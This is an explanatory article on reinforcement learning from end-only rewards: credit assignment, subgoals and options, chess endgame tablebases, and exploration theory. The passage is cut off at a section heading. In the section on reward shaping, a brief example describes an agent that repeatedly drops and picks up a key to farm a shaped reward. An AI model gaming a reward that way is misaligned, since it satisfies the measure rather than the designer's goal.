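# Learning from a single win-or-lose reward, and whether subgoals emerge

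## Win-or-lose rewards, subgoals and hierarchy

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent acts in an environment and learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Board games are the clearest examples of learning from a win-or-lose reward. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, receive only a score for the final result, and end up stronger than any human. Human players describe good chess in terms of intermediate aims, such as winning a pawn or getting the king to safety, but the program is not directly rewarded for any of them. Researchers disagree about whether this training produces intermediate aims anyway, whether such aims form a hierarchy, and whether designers ever need to supply them. Several of the famous examples also had much more help than a win-or-lose reward.

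### How a final reward reaches earlier moves

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) defines the standard terms. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a chess position, and takes an action, such as a move. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. After each action the environment gives a reward, a number that is often zero. An episode is a run from a starting state to a final one, such as a single game. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, each multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. In Murphy's example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting favours the quicker route. The value function is the expected return from each state under a given policy.

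An end-only reward comes once, at the end of an episode, if the agent wins or succeeds. This worsens two problems that Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, count among the fundamental challenges of learning from interaction. Exploration is the problem of choosing what experience to collect. An agent that has never succeeded has seen the same result every time, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions in a long sequence led to the result. A player who wins after sixty moves has probably made some poor ones, but the single reward does not distinguish them from the good ones.

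A small example shows how value estimates deal with credit. An agent must take a key, open a door, cross a hall and leave by an exit. Leaving pays 1, everything else pays 0, and the discount is 0.9. The agent keeps an estimated value for each of four states, all of them zero at the start. After every step it replaces the estimate for the state it has just left:

new value = reward received + 0.9 × value of the next state

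On the first success, only the last step changes a value, because only that step brings a reward. On the second success, the agent steps from the open door to a state that already has a value of 1, so the open door's value becomes 0.9. Each further success spreads value one step further back.

| Successes so far | No key yet | Key in hand | Door open | At the exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
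| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Practical methods usually move each estimate only part of the way towards its new figure, which takes more repetitions but reaches the same numbers. Once the estimates settle, taking the key moves the agent from a state worth 0.729 to one worth 0.81, although the key itself earns no reward. If the first room also contains a lamp, holding the lamp without the key is still worth 0.729, so picking it up wastes a step. In an interview, AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, described the same mechanism in chess, where every reward is zero until the game ends but the value function gives the player a running sense of doing better or worse.

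None of this starts until the agent first succeeds. If each of the four stages offered ten actions, only one of them useful, and a wrong choice ended the episode, an agent choosing at random would reach the exit on average once in 10,000 attempts. With eight stages, it would do so once in 100 million.

The rise in value also depends on the discount and on the agent's chance of failing. With no discount and a faultless policy, all four states are worth 1, so taking the key does not raise the value. With no discount and a 50% chance of failing at each stage, the four states are worth 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. A value that climbs in stages therefore reflects delay or the risk of error, and that risk depends on the agent as much as on the task.

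### Subgoals, options and hierarchy

A subgoal is an intermediate state or condition that makes the final goal easier to reach, such as holding the key in the example. Systems differ in where their subgoals come from. An explicit subgoal comes from the designer or from a dedicated part of the system, through a reward, an instruction or a goal-setting module. An implicit subgoal guides behaviour although no reward, instruction or module names it. The agent in the example goes for the key because the value is higher once it has the key, which makes holding the key an implicit subgoal in the simplest sense.

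Designers often make subgoals explicit through reward shaping, adding rewards for intermediate progress to speed up learning. They have to choose these rewards carefully. If the agent received 0.2 each time it picked up the key, and could drop it and pick it up again without limit, doing so forever would give a return of about 1.05, compared with 0.93 for taking the key once and leaving.

Hierarchy requires more than subgoals. In a hierarchical policy, a higher level chooses among units of behaviour that last many steps and can be reused in different situations. A flat policy picks each single action directly from the current situation, with no separate level that chooses subgoals. The agent in the example has a flat policy, since in each state it takes the action that leads to the highest value. It has an implicit subgoal but no hierarchy. Rewarding it for getting the key would make the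 subgoal explicit, but the policy would still be flat.

The usual formal unit of hierarchy is the option. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. In the paper's example, an option for opening a door may start wherever a door is present, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options and lets each one run until it stops. The paper also points out that any such arrangement determines a flat policy over single actions, although the action it picks may depend on which option is running as well as on the current state.

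So hierarchy is never necessary for describing the best behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues note in their survey that single actions can always represent an optimal policy, and that restricting an agent to a fixed set of options may rule the optimal policy out. Their example is a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The robot doesn't have to learn the motor control, but it fails on a door that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. The argument for hierarchy is that it makes learning more efficient. An agent that explores by committing to whole courses of action may find a distant reward sooner, and one that assigns credit to a few large decisions has fewer candidates to consider.

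### What would count as evidence

The evidence that a trained network has intermediate aims varies greatly in strength. The weakest kind is behaviour that seems to happen in stages, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. This doesn't show that the agent wanted the key in order to open the door, because the task itself may impose that order. Every agent that reaches the exit has taken the key first, including one that got there by luck. Hierarchical and flat policies can also produce the same behaviour, so the same moves could come from an agent that selects "fetch the key" as a unit or from one that picks every step afresh. Stephen Hanson, the psychologist who interviewed Sutton for AIhub, raised this problem about programs that play Go. He said that observers saw unfamiliar patterns on the board and spoke of creativity, but they were inferring it from the play, and nobody had taken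 the machine apart.

Researchers can partly test for subgoals with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a named quantity from a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. If a probe can predict well in advance that the agent is heading for the key, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to choose actions. A sufficiently powerful probe may even compute the answer itself from the position of the objects, so careful experimenters run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network for comparison.

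An intervention changes a network's internal activations to test whether they cause its behaviour. The experimenter replaces the pattern that the probe decodes as "key next" with the pattern for "lamp next" and watches where the agent goes. If it walks to the lamp, and random changes of similar size have no such effect, then the pattern helps cause the agent's behaviour and the network has an implicit subgoal in the full sense. Hierarchy also requires that the subgoal recur in different situations and that a higher-level process select it.

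### Two claims

The dispute conflates two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The emergence claim is that training on an end-only reward produces subgoal structure inside the agent. The exploration claim is that, with enough exploration, nobody needs to supply explicit subgoals. A network could play perfectly from memorised responses without any subgoals, which would favour the exploration claim and count against the emergence claim. Or a network could develop rich subgoal structure, but only after a designer's hints had led it to its first success.

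Taken literally, the exploration claim is almost trivially true for small problems. An agent that tries every action in every state of the key-and-door room often enough will learn the values in the table without help. The difficulty is how much experience this takes in a large problem. Theorists describe this in terms of coverage, which is how well the collected experience includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from the total reward of each episode is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to factors that grow polynomially with the length of the episode. This is encouraging for credit assignment, but the theorem assumes coverage, and an agent with an end-only reward still has to obtain that coverage.

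### "Reward is enough" and its critics

"Reward is enough" (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of the optimistic view. It proposes that intelligence and associated abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence, can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. On this view, even a simple reward is hard to maximise in a sufficiently rich environment, and the abilities develop because the agent cannot do well without them. In the AIhub interview, Sutton gave the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. He said it starts from winning alone and arrives at subtle notions of king safety and at subgoals, and he supported this claim by pointing to how the programs play. He also drew a limit that readers of the title tend to miss: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not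 for the solution." In his view, an agent may well need a model of the world and abstractions over its actions, but reward suffices to drive their creation.

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a published reply, disputes a different part of the hypothesis, the assumption that reward is a single number. Animals balance hunger, pain and company, and maximising a weighted sum of such objectives cannot produce every worthwhile trade-off between them. The objection is strong for general intelligence but hardly applies to win-or-lose games. The paper accepts that a board game such as Go may have one clearly defined objective.

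Researchers who think that hierarchy needs dedicated mechanisms disagree more directly. The most prominent example is Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which argues that reward carries too little information to teach an agent much without a huge number of trials. LeCun proposed that the agent learn a model of the world mainly by observing and predicting, at several levels of detail. A high level makes coarse forecasts over a long period, and the states it plans to pass through become targets for the level below, which works out finer actions to reach them. These are explicit subgoals in the sense used above, because a dedicated part of the system produces them. LeCun left open how the system would learn to break a complicated task into suitable pieces, which is arguably the hardest part of the proposal.

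Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning share his interest in structure, but they have a higher opinion of reward. Many in the field expected long games to require hierarchical methods, and OpenAI's researchers were surprised when their system for the video game Dota 2 managed without them. In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues make fairly modest claims about what hierarchy offers. They write that it remains unclear what good structure consists of. A poorly matched decomposition can slow learning down or lead to worse policies, and an agent that has to discover its own hierarchy must save enough effort by using it to make up for the effort of discovering it.

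The two camps have moved closer since 2021, or perhaps were never as far apart as their papers' titles suggest. Sutton, Precup and Singh had invented the option more than twenty years before they wrote "Reward is enough" with Silver. Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they expect long-term learning and planning to require temporal abstraction, which means treating long courses of action as units. LeCun has been working on an alternative to language models, and The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) mentions that he recently raised over a billion dollars for a laboratory working on other methods.

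Sutton's current proposal, Oak (short for "options and knowledge"), goes furthest in combining the two ideas. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, it keeps the principle that every goal reduces to maximising one scalar reward. But it also has a fixed procedure for making subgoals. The abstract of his NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*, gives five steps: the agent constructs a feature of its experience, poses a subtask based on that feature, learns an option that solves the subtask, learns a model of what the option does, and plans with the model. No human chooses the subgoals, but they are explicit because part of the system exists to pose them. In this design, a reward given only at the end would define the agent's purpose, and the hierarchy would come from general-purpose machinery built into the system. This is different from hierarchy appearing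 by itself in a flat network rewarded for winning. Nobody knows yet whether Oak works at scale. The Tech reports that, in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, Sutton said he had no large-scale examples to show, chiefly because neural networks still cannot learn continually and reliably.

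## Chess endgame tablebases and perfect play without subgoals

A chess endgame tablebase is a database of every legal position with a given small set of pieces, together with the result of each position when both sides play perfectly. A program that consults a tablebase plays those endings without error. The tablebase is the limiting case of full exploration, because it covers every one of these positions. A program computes it from the rules of chess instead of learning it by playing games or training a network.

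### Retrograde analysis

Programs build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which means working backwards from the end of the game. For king and queen against king, the program begins by listing every arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Rotating or reflecting the board always brings the black king to one of ten squares, which leaves at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for the queen, or about 37,000 arrangements. The program then works through the list:

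1. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
2. Mark every position in which White has at least one move to a position already marked as lost for Black.
3. Mark every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to positions already marked as won for White.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. White needs only one good move, but a position is lost for Black only if every reply fails, which is why steps 2 and 3 differ. The program also records the round in which it marked each position, and this gives the number of half-moves (moves by one side) to mate. A few entries from the table show how the marks spread:

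| Half-moves to mate | To move | White king | White queen | Black king | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | c6 | b7 | b8 | Checkmate |
| 0 | Black | c6 | d7 | d8 | Checkmate |
| 1 | White | c6 | f7 | b8 | Queen to b7 is mate |
| 1 | White | c6 | f7 | d8 | Queen to d7 is mate |
| 2 | Black | c6 | f7 | c8 | The king can go only to b8 or d8 |
| 3 | White | c5 | f7 | c8 | King to c6 reaches the row above |

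Larger tables depend on smaller ones, because a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, explains the order for building eight-piece tables. The seven-piece tables must already exist, and endings without pawns come before endings with one pawn, since a pawn may promote.

A program plays from the finished table by looking up the position that each legal move would produce. If the program is winning, it chooses the move that leads to the shortest distance to mate, and if it is losing, the longest. Neither building the table nor playing from it uses subgoals.

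A table that held only "win", "draw" or "loss" would give the correct result of every position, but a program using it could move from one won position to another forever without mating. The key-and-door example had the same problem with no discount and a faultless policy, where every state was worth 1. Recording the distance to mate prevents this in the same way as discounting, by making a quicker win worth more.

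Some modern tables use a subgoal. They store the distance to conversion instead of the distance to mate. Conversion is the next capture or promotion that keeps the win, or mate if that comes sooner. In one textbook position, White can take a rook at once and mate on the third move, or ignore the rook and mate on the second. A program that minimises the distance to conversion takes the rook, so it mates a move later than necessary. The widely used Syzygy tables measure the distance to the next capture or pawn move, because a player may claim a draw after fifty moves without either. According to Lichess, this is the only one of the usual measures that reliably avoids such draws where possible. The designers chose these subgoals explicitly, and the subgoals are safe because the tables count only moves that preserve the win.

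The Syzygy tables have covered every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings, since August 2018. They hold about 4.2 × 10^14 seven-piece positions in 18.4 terabytes. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the computation took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. There are about 3.8 × 10^16 eight-piece positions, almost a hundred times as many. In 2025 Lichess and the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky brought a partial eight-piece table online, limited to positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path to promotion. It takes up 63 tebibytes and covers 1.3% of eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. Lichess does not expect the full eight-piece tables soon.

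### Why a flat policy is enough

A program playing from a tablebase follows a flat policy, since it picks each move directly from the current position. Its success is a case of a general result from dynamic programming, which solves decision problems by working out the value of each state. *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) states the result for an agent with finitely many states and actions, where the expected reward and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and action. If the agent observes the state and discounts future reward, at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it always prescribes the same action in the same state.

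The optimal value V* of a state x satisfies the equation

V*(x) = max over a of [ R(x, a) + γ × Σ P(y | x, a) V*(y) ]

Here R(x, a) is the expected reward for action a in state x, γ is the discount factor, P(y | x, a) is the probability of moving to state y, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Although V* appears on both sides, the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ, so repeating the step makes every starting guess converge to the same answer. An agent that takes the maximising action in each state earns V*. A hierarchical policy cannot do better, because V* already allows for the best possible continuation.

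Chess also has an opponent. If the opponent plays a fixed policy, its replies are part of the environment and the theorem applies directly. For perfect play on both sides, the equation takes a minimum instead of a maximum when the opponent moves, and a flat policy is still enough.

Watkins and Dayan went on to prove that an agent can learn such a policy without knowing the rules. Q-learning, Watkins's method, keeps an estimate Q(x, a) of the return from taking action a in state x and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it updates the estimate:

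new Q(x, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(x, a) + α × [ r + γ × max over b of Q(y, b) ]

The learning rate α determines how far each update moves the estimate. The theorem guarantees that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates for each pair of state and action meet two conditions. The rates must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can reach the correct value from any starting point, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of random fluctuations shrinks to zero. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet both conditions.

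The proof shows why the repetition matters. In it, each step of experience is written on a card, and the deck defines an artificial decision problem in which taking an action means replaying a card with the same state and action. The learned estimates are exactly the optimal values for this problem. As cards accumulate for every state-action pair, the problem's rewards and probabilities approach those of the real environment, and so do its optimal values. If the agent stopped trying some action, the deck would never represent that action accurately. The result also extends to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end in a goal state, so it is relevant to games with a reward only at the end.

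Because these theorems rely on trying actions "infinitely often", they do not estimate how much experience a learner needs in practice. The convergence proof also assumes a look-up table with a separate entry for every state and action, and Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations. Their guarantee therefore does not extend to the neural networks needed for large problems, where the table would not fit in any memory.

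Both results also assume that the agent observes the full state, which in chess includes more than the board. Under the fifty-move rule, the same arrangement of pieces can be a win or a draw, depending on how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. Adding a move counter to the state solves the problem. If an agent cannot see the missing information, a rule that uses only the present observation may no longer be optimal, and the agent may have to remember past observations.

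### What subgoals save a searcher

Without a table, a program has to search, and subgoals can greatly shorten the search. Suppose each move offers 10 choices and the solution is 12 moves long. A blind search would have to cover 10^12 sequences. If the program is given the positions that the solution passes through after 4 and 8 moves, it can search three stretches of 4 moves separately. Each stretch has 10^4 sequences, so the total is 3 × 10^4, about 33 million times fewer.

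Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, gives the general form of this argument. He treats a subgoal as a set of states, and defines the distance from one subgoal to the next as the number of moves from the worst-placed state in the first set to the nearest state in the next. The amount of search grows exponentially with the longest of these distances, and the length of the whole solution matters much less. Korf compares the problem to crossing a stream on stepping stones, where the difficulty depends on the widest gap between stones, not the width of the stream.

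The saving disappears if the program does not know the waypoints. If it has to treat all 10^4 positions reachable in 4 moves as possible first waypoints, and do the same again from each of them, it is back to 10^12 sequences. *The Expected Value of Hierarchical Problem-Solving* analyses a case between these extremes, in which outline plans often look sound but have no workable details. Outline planning can speed up a search exponentially if every outline can be filled in. Otherwise, the program may have to try many outlines before it finds one that works. The analysis predicts that outlines still save a great deal of search if the chance of filling one in is very high or very low, but may bring no benefit if the chance is in between.

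Natural-looking subgoals can also be poor guides to progress. Korf tested this on the 2 × 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, which has 3,674,160 states. He searched outwards from the solved cube and recorded the shortest distance from every state, which amounts to building a tablebase for a one-player puzzle. The average distance was 8.76 moves and the maximum was 11. He then tried four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of small cubes in place, and none correlated positively with closeness to the solution. States that looked nearly solved were further from the solution than average.

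The subgoals of Rubik's Cube also interact, because a solver generally has to disturb the small cubes already in place to position the others. Korf handled this with macros, which are fixed sequences of moves that may undo earlier subgoals along the way but restore them by the end and achieve one more. Macros are an early relative of options. They also save memory, because a puzzle with n parts, each with k possible values, has k^n states but needs only about kn macros. Korf's program solved the standard 3 × 3 × 3 cube in 86 moves on average, compared with 125 for ten people in an informal survey. But its solutions are usually longer than necessary, because the shortest solution may not pass through the chosen subgoals.

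Korf identified one subgoal that never causes conflicts on the cube: reaching any state one move closer to the goal. He knew of no way to recognise such a state except brute-force search or an exhaustive table. A tablebase player in effect follows this subgoal at every turn. Every position on the shortest path to mate is an implicit subgoal in the same simple sense that holding the key was, so calling a position a subgoal no longer distinguishes it from the others on the path. Subgoals help a searcher when they are few and easy to recognise without the table.

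### Goals extracted from tablebases

Some researchers have tried to recover subgoals of this more useful kind from finished tablebases. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) proposed a method that uses the distances in the table to divide an ending automatically into stages with different objectives. For each stage, the method learns a function that scores positions, which a program then uses in an ordinary search through moves and replies. One of their endings was king and queen against king and rook. They wanted the program to play like a human expert, who reaches each goal reliably but not always by the quickest route.

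In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases*, Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko later studied the mate with king, bishop and knight against a lone king. This ending is notoriously difficult for human players and can take 33 moves even with perfect play. The researchers combined search with a form of machine learning in which a chess expert explains particular examples and the program must take these explanations into account when it forms its rules. They used it to produce an ordered set of goals for teaching the ending. A student can remember a few such goals, but not a table of about two million positions. In outline, the usual strategy is to drive the lone king to the edge of the board and then to a corner of the bishop's colour, where White can force mate.

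A program playing this ending from the tablebase also drives the king to the edge and then into the correct corner. It only compares distances to mate, although an observer could easily conclude that it was pursuing those goals. Deleting the list of goals would not change its moves. So subgoals can compress a solution for a player with limited memory without being part of the solution. A short list works only if the ending has enough regularity to summarise, so the subgoals are not arbitrary. But an expert helped to draw up this list, so it is weak evidence about which goals a system would develop from wins and losses alone.

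In other endings, perfect play may not reduce to a short list of goals that a person could follow. The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* reports that the longest eight-piece win Bourzutschky found among the endings without pawns was 584 moves, though many people had expected wins of more than 1,000. That figure measures the distance to conversion, for which the seven-piece record is 517. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some of the longest six-piece wins and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before.

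## How much exploration a win-or-lose reward requires

A program can build a tablebase because the rules of chess let it list every position. A learning agent has to reach each state through its own actions, and if the only reward comes at the end, it gets no feedback until it first wins. How much experience it needs depends heavily on how it explores.

### The combination lock

Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. A display shows how many correct presses the agent has made, and a wrong press jams the lock until the next episode. The reward is 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. An agent that presses buttons at random opens the lock on average once every 2^20 (1,048,576) episodes.

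Now suppose the agent keeps a record of the buttons it has tried at each stage. At every stage it repeats the press that worked before, or tries an untested button if none has worked yet. Each stage has only two buttons, so a wrong press reveals the right one. The agent therefore fails at most once at each of the 20 stages, and needs at most 21 episodes to win.

| Presses in the sequence | Random agent, average episodes | Record-keeping agent, average episodes | Record-keeping agent, worst case |
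|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 11 | 21 |
| 40 | about 1.1 × 10^12 | 21 | 41 |

Both agents face the same reward, and neither receives anything until the lock opens, so a rare reward alone does not make a problem hard. The random agent fails because its exploration is undirected, meaning that it picks actions at random regardless of what has happened before. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces this term to Sebastian Thrun, who in 1992 distinguished undirected exploration from directed exploration, which uses what the agent has learned. A simple directed method counts the visits to each state and favours states with few visits.

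Many practical systems use ε-greedy, a mostly undirected method in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best so far and occasionally takes a random one. In a problem with a single repeated decision, such as choosing among slot machines, ε-greedy is only slower than the best methods. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that on a combination lock, the number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A standard remedy is optimism, which means treating an untested action as though it might lead to the best possible result. This leads the agent to test the action, and the experience it needs grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

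Undirected exploration works well in some environments, and *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) looks for conditions that guarantee this. Much depends on how far a mistake sets the agent back. If a wrong press moved the lock back one stage instead of jamming it, and the agent could keep pressing, pressing at random would open it after 420 presses on average. If a wrong press sent the lock back to the start, the average would be 2,097,150 presses.

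The display also helps exploration by letting the agent return to the furthest point it has reached and continue from there, even though it provides no reward and identifies no subgoal. Without the display, and with no sign that the lock had jammed, the agent could identify its situation only by the buttons it had pressed. Every sequence of presses would be a separate state, and even a perfectly systematic agent might have to try all 1,048,576 sequences.

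### Exploring before the goal is known

An agent that had explored an environment thoroughly could plan for any goal in it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much experience this takes. Their agent first explores for a number of episodes without seeing any reward. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must find a good policy using only the data it recorded. For a win-or-lose reward, a good policy is one whose chance of winning is within ε of the best possible.

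Some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does. In one of the paper's examples, even the best policy reaches a certain state only once in a million episodes. The agent can ignore such states, because they contribute almost nothing to its expected return. Jin and colleagues therefore define a state as significant if some policy reaches it with at least a small fixed probability, and they require the agent to cover only the significant states. Their algorithm has four steps:

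1. For each state and each time step, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that time, and run an existing learning algorithm to find policies that earn it.
2. Collect data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and following it for an episode.
3. Use the data to estimate the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action.
4. When a real reward function arrives, compute a policy for it from these estimates.

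The main results below are for an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. They omit constants, logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks.

| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Prepare for any reward, using this algorithm | H^5 × S^2 × A / ε^2 |
| Prepare for any reward, minimum for any algorithm in the worst case | H^2 × S^2 × A / ε^2 |
| Learn with one reward specified in advance | H^2 × S × A / ε^2 |

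Preparing for every possible goal therefore requires more exploration by a factor of S. The agent needs less exploration if it has to prepare for only a limited number of goals. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm that handles N possible reward functions, and the exploration it requires grows in proportion to S and to the logarithm of N.

Exploring everything first is realistic only for small problems, because S can be so large that even polynomial growth in S is unmanageable. A room with 50 independent switches has about 10^15 states. In an environment with as many states as the seven-piece chess tablebases have positions, S^2 would be about 1.8 × 10^29. These are worst-case figures for environments with no known structure. An agent that knows the rules or can generalise between similar states may need far less exploration.

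The method also uses explicit subgoals. In the first step, the algorithm rewards itself for reaching each state at each time step. Because it tries all of these subgoals, no designer needs to choose good ones, and in that sense the theorem supports the exploration claim. However, the algorithm pursues a large number of useless subgoals.

### Coverage and outcome-only data

An agent does not have to explore everything if its data includes what a good policy would do. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie's theorem, which compares a single total reward with a reward at every step, assumes such data. It concerns offline learning, in which the agent has a fixed set of recorded episodes and cannot collect more. Each record contains the states, the actions and the total reward.

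For example, past candidates might have guessed at random on a quiz with 20 true-or-false questions, and the examiner recorded each candidate's answers and total score, but not which answers were right. A reward function assigns points to every possible answer, and the learner chooses the function whose totals for the recorded papers have the smallest squared differences from the real scores. Because the guesses vary from paper to paper, the learner can work out what each answer is worth if it has enough totals. An ordinary learning algorithm can then use the estimated points as if somebody had marked every question.

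The accuracy of the estimate depends on coverage, and there are two ways to measure it. State-action coverage compares how often a target policy and the data visit each state and action at each step. The coefficient C is the largest ratio between the two:

C = max over steps, states and actions of [ probability under the target policy / probability in the data ]

Trajectory coverage is the same ratio computed over complete episodes. In the quiz, a policy that answers every question correctly gives each right answer with probability 1, while guessing candidates give it with probability 1/2, so C is 2. But a guessing candidate gets every answer right with probability only 1/1,048,576, so the trajectory coefficient is 1,048,576.

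Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller coefficient is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated return of the target policy is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √( C × log(M/δ) / n )

where H is the number of steps, M is the number of candidate reward functions and n is the number of recorded episodes. The bound assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that total rewards lie between 0 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data, while doubling C takes twice as much data for the same accuracy.

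The difficulty in the proof is that errors at different steps might cancel in the recorded data but not under a new policy. The estimate might give one step too many points and another too few, and still match every total. The proof uses the fact that, once the agent is in a given state, what happens next does not depend on how it got there. If many episodes pass through a state, they combine different beginnings with different endings. Errors that varied from one beginning to another could not cancel against all of these endings, so they would show up in the totals. Any error that does not show up there must be nearly constant or involve states that rarely occur in the data, and the target policy can visit those states at most C times as often as they occur in the data.

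Suppose instead that the quiz gave a reward of 1 for a perfect paper and 0 for anything else. The reward would no longer be the sum of points for each answer, so the state would have to include whether all the answers so far had been right. Candidates who answer at random almost never reach the last question with every earlier answer right, so C rises to 1,048,576. The data is then almost useless, although the theorem still holds.

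This limits what the theorem contributes to the debate about win-or-lose rewards. A chess program designed on the basis that only the result counts has no hidden step rewards to recover, because the total reward is the reward for the last step. Its difficulty is coverage. Jia and colleagues note that, in the worst case, any algorithm needs at least about C/ε^2 episodes, even with a reward at every step. The basic version of their method also needs data that covers every policy the learner might choose. A more cautious version, which penalizes policies that the data covers poorly, needs good coverage only of the best policy.

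The two coefficients are equal if the state contains the whole history. This is true of a language model whose state is all the text so far, because reaching a particular final state means writing a particular text.

The same paper shows how to make useful step rewards from outcomes alone. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the average expected return in that state, both under some reference policy. If the agent can play many episodes from a given state, it can estimate the advantage from their final results. Using advantages as step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the reference policy, because their expected sum differs from the original return only by a constant. Using the expected return after each action without subtracting the average can lead the agent to a worse policy.

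### Collecting the data online

An agent learning online must achieve good coverage through its own exploration. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) measures this difficulty by coverability, the smallest coverage coefficient that any dataset could achieve for all the policies under consideration. The combination lock has at most four combinations of state and action at each step, because the lock is either jammed or on course and the agent can press either button. A dataset that contained all four equally often would have a coefficient of 4, so good coverage is possible, but data from random presses has a coefficient of 1,048,576.

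Their algorithm uses optimism. It considers pairs of a value function and a reward function, and looks for a pair that fits the data and also predicts a high return from the starting state. It then acts on that prediction. If the prediction is too high, the new data exposes the error. The number of episodes needed is roughly

coverability × d × H^3 / ε^2

where d measures the complexity of the sets of functions that the algorithm considers. The guarantee holds if these sets contain close approximations to the true value and reward functions, and if a further set can represent the result of applying one step of value updating to any candidate. For environments without randomness in their transitions, Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that needs only a good approximation to the value function. In such environments the reward for a step equals the fall in value across it, so a single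 set of value estimates also predicts the total reward.

The agent has to fit the two functions jointly. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first settles on a reward function and then explores using it can get stuck in a region where it never collects the data that would correct a mistake in that function.

They also found a two-step case in which learning from totals is exponentially harder than learning from step rewards, even though the learner already knows how actions lead from one state to another. The reward for each step depends on a weighted sum of d features, passed through a fixed function. With a separate reward for each step, existing algorithms find a policy within ε of the best in about d^2/ε^2 episodes. With only the total, every algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

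This is consistent with the positive result, which depends on low coverability. Algorithms that see step rewards can succeed here without low coverability because the rewards have a simple mathematical form, and summing them hides that form. The separation also requires rewards at more than one step, because if all the reward came at the last step, the total would carry the same information as the step rewards. The result is therefore a warning about tasks that report only an overall score. It does not show that a pure win-or-lose game is exponentially harder than the same game with its rewards listed step by step.

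These results concern the number of episodes, not computing time, and the first of the two online algorithms involves an optimisation that nobody knows how to carry out efficiently in general. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) studied environments in which a small number of hidden states produce complicated observations, such as images. The number of episodes needed is modest because it depends on the number of hidden states, not the number of possible images. But they constructed a family of these environments in which exploring takes far more computation than learning to predict a quantity from the observations. Their proof assumes that a certain noisy decoding problem is hard, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. An agent may therefore be able to gather enough experience but still be unable to work out where to explore next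 in a reasonable time.

### Easy examples and the chain task

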